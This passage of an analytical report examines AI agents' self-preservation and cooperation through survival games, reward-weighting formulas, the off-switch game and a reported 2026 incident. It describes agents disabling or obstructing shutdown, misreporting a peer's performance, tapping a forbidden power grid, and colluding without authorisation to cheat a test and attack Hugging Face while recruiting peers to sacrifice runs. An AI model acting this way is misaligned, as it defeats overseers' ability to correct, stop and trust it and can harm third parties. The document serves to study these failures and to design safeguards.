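A second experiment put survival in conflict with a task. GPT-4o pursued a treasure in 33% of trials when the only path led through deadly poison, compared with 100% when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro pursued it in every trial despite the poison. The correct choice depends on whether the payoff measures the task or the agent's survival.

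DECIDE-SIM, from *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), comes closer to a proper test because its goal is explicit. Four copies of a model must survive 13 turns, and each copy uses one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery, give each other power, or tap a forbidden grid that supplies hospitals and homes. In the hardest version, all four agents survive if each draws 2.5 units from the battery.

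If the payoff depends only on survival, equal shares are both the team optimum and a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that is certain to survive gains nothing by taking more. But an agent may take more than its share if it doesn't trust the others to stop at 2.5 units. Each agent can draw up to 5 units in a turn, so if the battery holds just enough for four equal shares, two distrustful agents can empty it.

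In 570 runs with 11 AI models, Mohammadi and Yavari found that agents almost never gave each other power. Only half of the agents that avoided the forbidden grid survived. All of them could have survived by cooperating, but they didn't reach this equilibrium. Scarcity made nearly half of the AI models break the rule more often, while some tapped the grid even when they had plenty of power. A game-theoretic model based purely on survival can explain the effect of scarcity, but not why agents used the grid when they didn't need it.

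Both 2025 experiments used models that are now old, and there seem to be no published reruns with current ones. The 2025 results therefore aren't a reliable guide to how today's agents will behave.

### Whether simple games are worth keeping

A common objection is that toy dilemmas reveal little about real deployments. Paliskara and colleagues criticise GovSim and similar tests because they measure points in a game instead of results that matter to a user, and because none resembles a deployment where each agent acts for a different person. They propose simulating recognisable work, such as sharing a token budget or booking urgent patients at a full clinic, and comparing the team with a single agent doing the same job. Akkil and colleagues object to short tests of isolated agents because an agent's behaviour can change over days and depend on which other agents are present.

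The results above support much of this criticism. The idle agents and unread messages in *Worse Together* wouldn't appear in a game that forces every player to move and shows everyone the same information. A two-move version of Anthropic's conflict would also have excluded the truces.

Bad results in realistic tests are hard to interpret because they can have many causes. In Yadav and colleagues' game, agents lose nothing by sharing and the best plan is obvious, so the experimenters could distinguish agents that wouldn't share from agents that couldn't do the task. Simple games are also much cheaper to repeat. Running 74 scenarios from *Worse Together* once each with a team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario, so few researchers can afford to vary the payoffs, the wording and the team size while keeping everything else fixed.

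The two approaches work better together because a simple game can identify which feature of a system should matter, and an experimenter can then change only that feature in a realistic setting. For example, the survival game predicts that agents have less reason to harm a partner if its unspent budget doesn't pass to them. To test this with the shared token budget, the experimenter could cancel the tokens a stopped job would have used, instead of leaving them for the other agents. If agents stopped their peers' jobs much less often after learning of this rule, the freed tokens were probably the reason for the takeovers. If they stopped jobs as often as before, the survival game would be the wrong explanation, however well it had fit the original data.

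## Setting how much an agent values its own and other agents' survival

The experiments in the last section did not change the agents' goals. A developer can also try to change them, by training an agent to care more or less about its own survival and that of other agents. An agent that cares enough about its colleagues will take a risk without the payment an auction would have to offer. But the same concern can give it a reason to obstruct a colleague's shutdown.

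### When a self-risking act pays

Suppose an agent's payoff is

own reward + *w* × (total reward of the other agents).

The weight *w* is 0 for a selfish agent and 1 for an agent that values each colleague's reward as much as its own. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also weights the agent's own reward, but only the ratio of the two weights affects the agent's choices.

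If a self-risking act lowers the agent's own expected reward by *C* and raises the others' total by *G*, the payoff changes by *wG* − *C*. The act therefore pays when

*wG* > *C*.

Suppose five agents use the same unreliable tool. Each has a 40% chance of finishing a task worth 50 units, so each expects 20 units. One of them could test the tool and tell the other four how to avoid its fault. That would raise their chances to 50%, a gain of 5 units each and 20 in total. But the test has a 50% chance of crashing the tester's run, and the tester learns the result too late to use it, so its own chance of finishing falls to 20%, a loss of 10 units. It should run the test if *w* is above 10/20, or 0.5.

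The team gains a net 10 units, so a principal that wants the highest total reward would want the test. But adding up rewards is only one way to score a group, and a principal that needs all five tasks finished might not want it.

The threshold depends heavily on the agent's chance of finishing and on the size of the group. An agent with little budget left might have only a 4% chance of finishing. It expects 2 units and loses 1 of them by testing, so it volunteers at any *w* above 0.05. An agent with no chance of finishing loses nothing by testing, so it volunteers at any positive *w*. If the test helps 40 colleagues instead of four, they gain 200 units, and even an agent with a 40% chance of finishing volunteers at any *w* above 0.05.

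### Relatives, copies and team spirit

Biologists know this inequality as Hamilton's rule, after W. D. Hamilton, who published it in 1964. A gene for helping relatives spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is what the helper loses in offspring, *b* is what the relative gains, and *r* is how closely they are related. For full siblings *r* is 1/2 and for cousins it is 1/8. In the example, a sibling would just break even by testing the tool, and a cousin would not test it.

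Copies of one model look like clones, for which *r* is 1, but their *w* still depends on their goals. Their *w* can be 0 if those goals are indexical, meaning that each copy's goal is to finish its own task itself.

Training also differs from inheritance. If training scores each run separately, testing lowers the tester's score by 10 units on average, so training makes testing rarer even though the other copies together gain 20 units. If training scores every run on the team's total, testing raises the tester's score by 10 units and becomes more common.

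OpenAI used an adjustable version of this in OpenAI Five, a system from the 2010s that played the video game Dota 2 as a team of five characters. A setting called "team spirit", here *τ*, mixed each character's own reward with the team's average:

(1 − *τ*) × own reward + *τ* × average reward of the team.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the developers raised the setting, *τ*, during training from 0.3 to 0.8 in one run and to 1.0 in another. In a team of five, *w* = *τ*/(5 − 4*τ*), so *w* is 0.08 when *τ* is 0.3, 0.44 when it is 0.8 and 1 when it is 1.0. The tool test would require *τ* to be above 0.83. Characters in Dota 2 return to the game some time after they die, so the agents were learning to accept a delay rather than permanent death.

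Averaging also limits how much reward an agent will sacrifice for a large group. At a setting of 0.3, if each colleague gains 5 units, the agent will give up at most about 2.1 units of its own reward, however many colleagues there are. With a fixed *w* on the total, the amount it will give up grows without limit as the group gets larger.

A high weight has a drawback in training. When all agents in a group have the same weights, some start to ignore their own task and work only for the shared reward, according to *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020). In its experiments, groups whose members had different weights learned individual behaviour that was more broadly useful.

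Agents can also agree by contract to give weight to each other's rewards. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) let each agent promise a share of its future reward to the others, and calculate the largest share each can keep while the best result for the group is still in everyone's interest. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that gives an agent 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, that share is 60%. An agent that exploits its partner then keeps 3 of its 5 units, the same as it would get if both cooperated. In the tool test, each agent could keep only a third. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games with changing states by training agents and observing what they learn.

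Contracts have the advantage that selfish agents would sign them. But when survival is at stake, they have the same weakness as payments, because an agent whose run has ended can't use its share of the others' reward. A trained weight avoids this problem, since the agent only has to care about the result when it chooses.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated without authorisation during a cybersecurity test in which the company had meant to keep them apart. They tried to cheat on the test together, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some of these agents risked or ended their own runs to get information for the group. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief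 scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

The group's main coordinating agent often appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could make them lose their task. Some agents did this without being persuaded. After one agent proposed a certain kind of experiment, several others near the end of their budgets tried it, although they would never see the results. One described this in its reasoning as altruistic.

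Many of the agents also thought they had already lost their score, because they had seen an answthat the group had obtained improperly and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it. One agent told another that it would lose nothing by running an experiment, and that the result would save hundreds of others. In the formula, *C* was close to zero and *G* was large, so a tiny *w* would have been enough.

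But the agents had misjudged both numbers. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so these agents could still have passed. Suppose an agent in the tool test is in fact certain to get its 50 units. It would lose 25 by testing, more than the other four's combined gain, so it shouldn't volunteer even at a *w* of 1. In the incident, the others also had little to gain, because they too could have passed without the information. The passes would have been undeserved, so OpenAI lost little useful work, but the same mistake on a real task could waste a good run.

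Recruiters sometimes pressed agents hard. One agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to honour its commitment, and it apparently went ahead, reasoning that this was fair despite its gut feeling. A second agent still had a very large budget and worried about forfeiting its chance. Others told it "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW", and it agreed, reasoning that "Our own utility maybe already near zero." In a third case, an agent allowed an experiment only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer did.

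Not every agent accepted the risk. One cancelled its own experiment minutes before submitting its task. It had estimated the risk of failing at perhaps more than 20%, and thought the result would matter in less than 5% of cases. The formula predicts this behavior for an agent with something to lose, unless its *w* is high or the group is very large.

It is unclear how common such acts were, because Wijk and colleagues describe a number of cases but give no rate. They had six days to analyse a very large amount of material and left much of the work to AI agents, which they found unreliable and often too charitable towards the agents in the transcripts.

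### Four explanations

An agent that believes its score is lost gives up nothing by helping the group, so its choice reveals little about *w*. A selfish agent in that position would be indifferent, and a request might be enough to make it help. Several explanations therefore fit the same acts but predict different behavior in new situations.

| Explanation | Others would gain, but nobody asks | Someone asks, but nobody would gain | Further prediction |
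|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded the group's result | The agent volunteers | It refuses | The behaviour grows with training on shared rewards |
| Agents follow instructions they find in their environment | It does nothing | It obeys | The behaviour stops if agents learn to distrust unauthorised requests |
| Agents are agreeable | It may help | It often gives in, especially after a promise | Humans who ask get the same help |
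| Agents imitate human examples in their training data | It volunteers if the situation resembles a story of sacrifice | It gives in if the request fits such a story | The behaviour appears without multi-agent training and changes with the wording |

The incident gives some support to each of the first two explanations. In the unprompted experiments and the cancelled one, agents seem to have weighed the group's gain against their own loss. The recruiters' successes look more like obedience, and one agent reasoned, "We should obey collective." Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken requests on the message board for instructions.

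OpenAI confirms in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it trained the research model behind most of the activity for persistence and multi-agent collaboration, among other abilities. Its frontier models learn to launch a few subagents, delegate work to them and exchange information through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without that tool improvised their own channels, and training reinforced this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the improvised channels to generalisation from multi-agent training, and lists agents adopting goals from one another as a separate problem.

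OpenAI doesn't say in either document how it divided rewards among agents that worked together, which is the information most needed to support the group-reward explanation. Training with subagents isn't enough to support it, because a subagent that never submits an answer has no score to give up and can learn to be useful to a team without learning to sacrifice anything. It could, however, learn to treat messages from other agents as orders, which would support the second explanation. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

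An experimenter could tell the explanations apart by running the middle two columns of the table as two versions of one task, with agents that know they still have a good chance of success. Replacing the AI colleagues with humans would test agreeableness. Comparing a model before and after multi-agent training would show whether that training matters.

OpenAI is building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This remedy should work well if the agents were following orders, but an agent that learned to maximise a group's reward might still volunteer without being asked.

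### Weights and the off switch

A principal may also want to stop an agent that would rather continue. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent has a reason to allow this. In its model, a robot doesn't know how much its plan is worth to a human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait, which lets the human switch the robot off.

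Suppose a robot's plan is worth 10 units to a human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the plan's value and stops it only when it is harmful, waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. A robot whose only goal is to benefit the human should therefore leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both good and harmful outcomes.

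The result depends on the human's judgement. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 10*e*, which is better than acting only if *e* is below 0.3. A robot that is certain its plan is good won't wait if there is any chance the human will make the wrong choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that if the human isn't fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Some deference would be unwise, though. In an example from the original paper, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

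The robot in this game places no value on its own survival. Suppose instead that it values continuing to run at 20 units, on top of the plan's value to the human. If it waits, it has a 70% chance of continuing, so its expected payoff is 7 + 0.7 × 20 = 21. If it disables the switch, it is certain to continue, and its expected payoff is 4 + 20 = 24. The robot now has a reason to disable the switch, even though it still cares about the human and the human never makes a mistake.

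A colleague that could disable the robot's switch faces a similar choice. It cares about the human's benefit and puts a weight *w* on the robot's reward. Obstructing the shutdown brings the robot 6 more units on average and leaves the human 3 units worse off, so the colleague obstructs it when 6*w* > 3, or when *w* is above 0.5. This is the inequality from the tool test, with the human's loss on the right-hand side. An agent with a *w* of 0.6 would run the useful test and also obstruct the shutdown, while one with a *w* of 0.4 would do neither. Adjusting *w* alone can't produce an agent that takes risks for its colleagues but always lets a human stop them.

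Evidence suggests that current training already gives models some reason to protect each other. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) told eight leading models about their past dealings with another AI model, then gave them tasks that could lead to its shutdown. Nobody told the models to protect it, but all eight sometimes did so against their instructions, for example by misreporting its performance or interfering with the shutdown. They did this even for uncooperative peers, and more often for cooperative ones. In the formula, *w* would be above zero and depend on the history between the two models.

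*Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026) repeated the study's main tests with five of the models. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. When it replaced the AI peer with a human employee who might be fired, it found no significant difference in how much four models protected the human and the AI. This result is more consistent with the models being agreeable than with their being loyal to other AI systems, although the replication didn't establish a cause.

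Models may also be imitating people. *New research reveals AI models refuse to kill each other* reports that the study's lead researchers think models have absorbed human concerns with survival and loyalty from their training text. The effect appears in models from several companies, which makes it less likely that one company's multi-agent training explains it. Neither explanation means that agents will always sacrifice themselves. In a scarcity simulation from 2025, agents almost never gave each other power, and Anthropic's copies sabotaged one another when their tasks were incompatible.

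### Choosing what an agent should want to preserve

Some of the ways a designer can try to make an agent accept shutdown also make it more willing to take part in a dangerous experiment. The table compares four designs for an agent whose remaining run is worth 20 units. In the off-switch example, the agent resists if shutdown would reduce its own expected reward by more than 3 units. In the tool test, the agent's colleagues gain 20 units, and the agent has a 50% chance of crashing permanently.

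| Design | What a shutdown takes from the agent | Does it resist? | Smallest *w* at which it volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 units | yes | 0.5 |
| It values the function, and a replacement would preserve 90% of the value | 2 units | no | 0.05 |
| It is indifferent to its own continuation | nothing | no | any above 0 |
| A saved state preserves 90% of the value | 2 units | no | 0.05 |
| It needs the principal's approval for self-risking acts | 20 units | yes | it doesn't volunteer without approval |

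An agent that values the function wants its task finished but doesn't mind which instance finishes it. It has little reason to resist a routine replacement and good reason to leave clear notes for its successor. But if the principal wants to end the function itself, no replacement will follow, and the agent again stands to lose all 20 units. It may then resist more effectively than an agent concerned only with itself, because it can ask other instances to continue the work. In the July incident, the agent that started the message board kept an unauthorised project going by handing its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The same handover would be good practice on an authorised project.

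Indifference goes further by removing the agent's stake in whether it continues. For example, a designer could credit an agent with the 20 units it expected to earn whenever the principal shuts it down. This doesn't require the human to be right or the agent to be uncertain. However, an indifferent agent has no reason to protect its off switch, so a small benefit from disabling the switch could be enough to make it do so. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, earlier work on this approach by Soares and others at best made an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. If the indifference extends to crashes as well as shutdowns, the agent becomes the easiest to recruit. It may also obstruct other agents' shutdown unless the designer removes its concern for their survival too.

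Saving an agent's state reduces how much it loses by stopping, without changing its preferences. In the off-switch example, the agent stops resisting once the saved state preserves more than half of its run's value. Saving state also gives colleagues less reason to obstruct a shutdown. With 90% preserved, obstruction spares the robot a loss of only 0.6 units, so a colleague would need a *w* above 5 to do it. A saved state lets a principal correct a mistaken shutdown, which makes it easier to stop an agent on suspicion alone.

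Saved states help only if the agent expects someone to restore it. An agent that the principal stops because its plan is harmful may have good reason to doubt this, so saved states help least when stopping the agent matters most. Restoring the full state can also bring back whatever made the agent dangerous, so promising to restore every agent would be unwise. A false promise might work only until agents learn that it is false.

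Limits on self-risking acts address recruitment directly. A principal could forbid an agent to take any action with more than, say, a 5% chance of ending its run unless the principal approves. The limit works without anyone knowing the agent's *w*, and large claimed benefits to the group don't override it. But it also blocks useful volunteers when the principal is slow to answer, for example when a server is about to fail. The platform should estimate the risk where it can, because agents in the July incident misjudged what they had to lose. The rule also needs an exception for shutdown by the principal, or an agent might cite the rule as a reason to stay running.

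Approval and saved states complement each other because a saved state gives an agent less reason to resist the principal, while the approval rule stops other agents from exploiting its willingness to stop. Approval does little about peer preservation, however, because an agent can misreport a colleague's performance without risking its own run. To address this, a principal can have a person or an unrelated program check the evidence before a shutdown decision, so that no single agent's report determines the decision.

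Another option is to give agents with impossible tasks something to lose. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a set that none of its models had ever solved. It now rewards models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Suppose an agent is rewarded with 10 units for honestly reporting that its task is impossible. If it could lose that reward by joining a risky experiment, its *C* is up to 10 instead of zero. In the tool test, where the crash risk is 50%, its *C* would be 5 and it would volunteer only if *w* were above 0.25. But the reward has to depend on the task actually being impossible, or agents will give up on hard tasks they could have finished.
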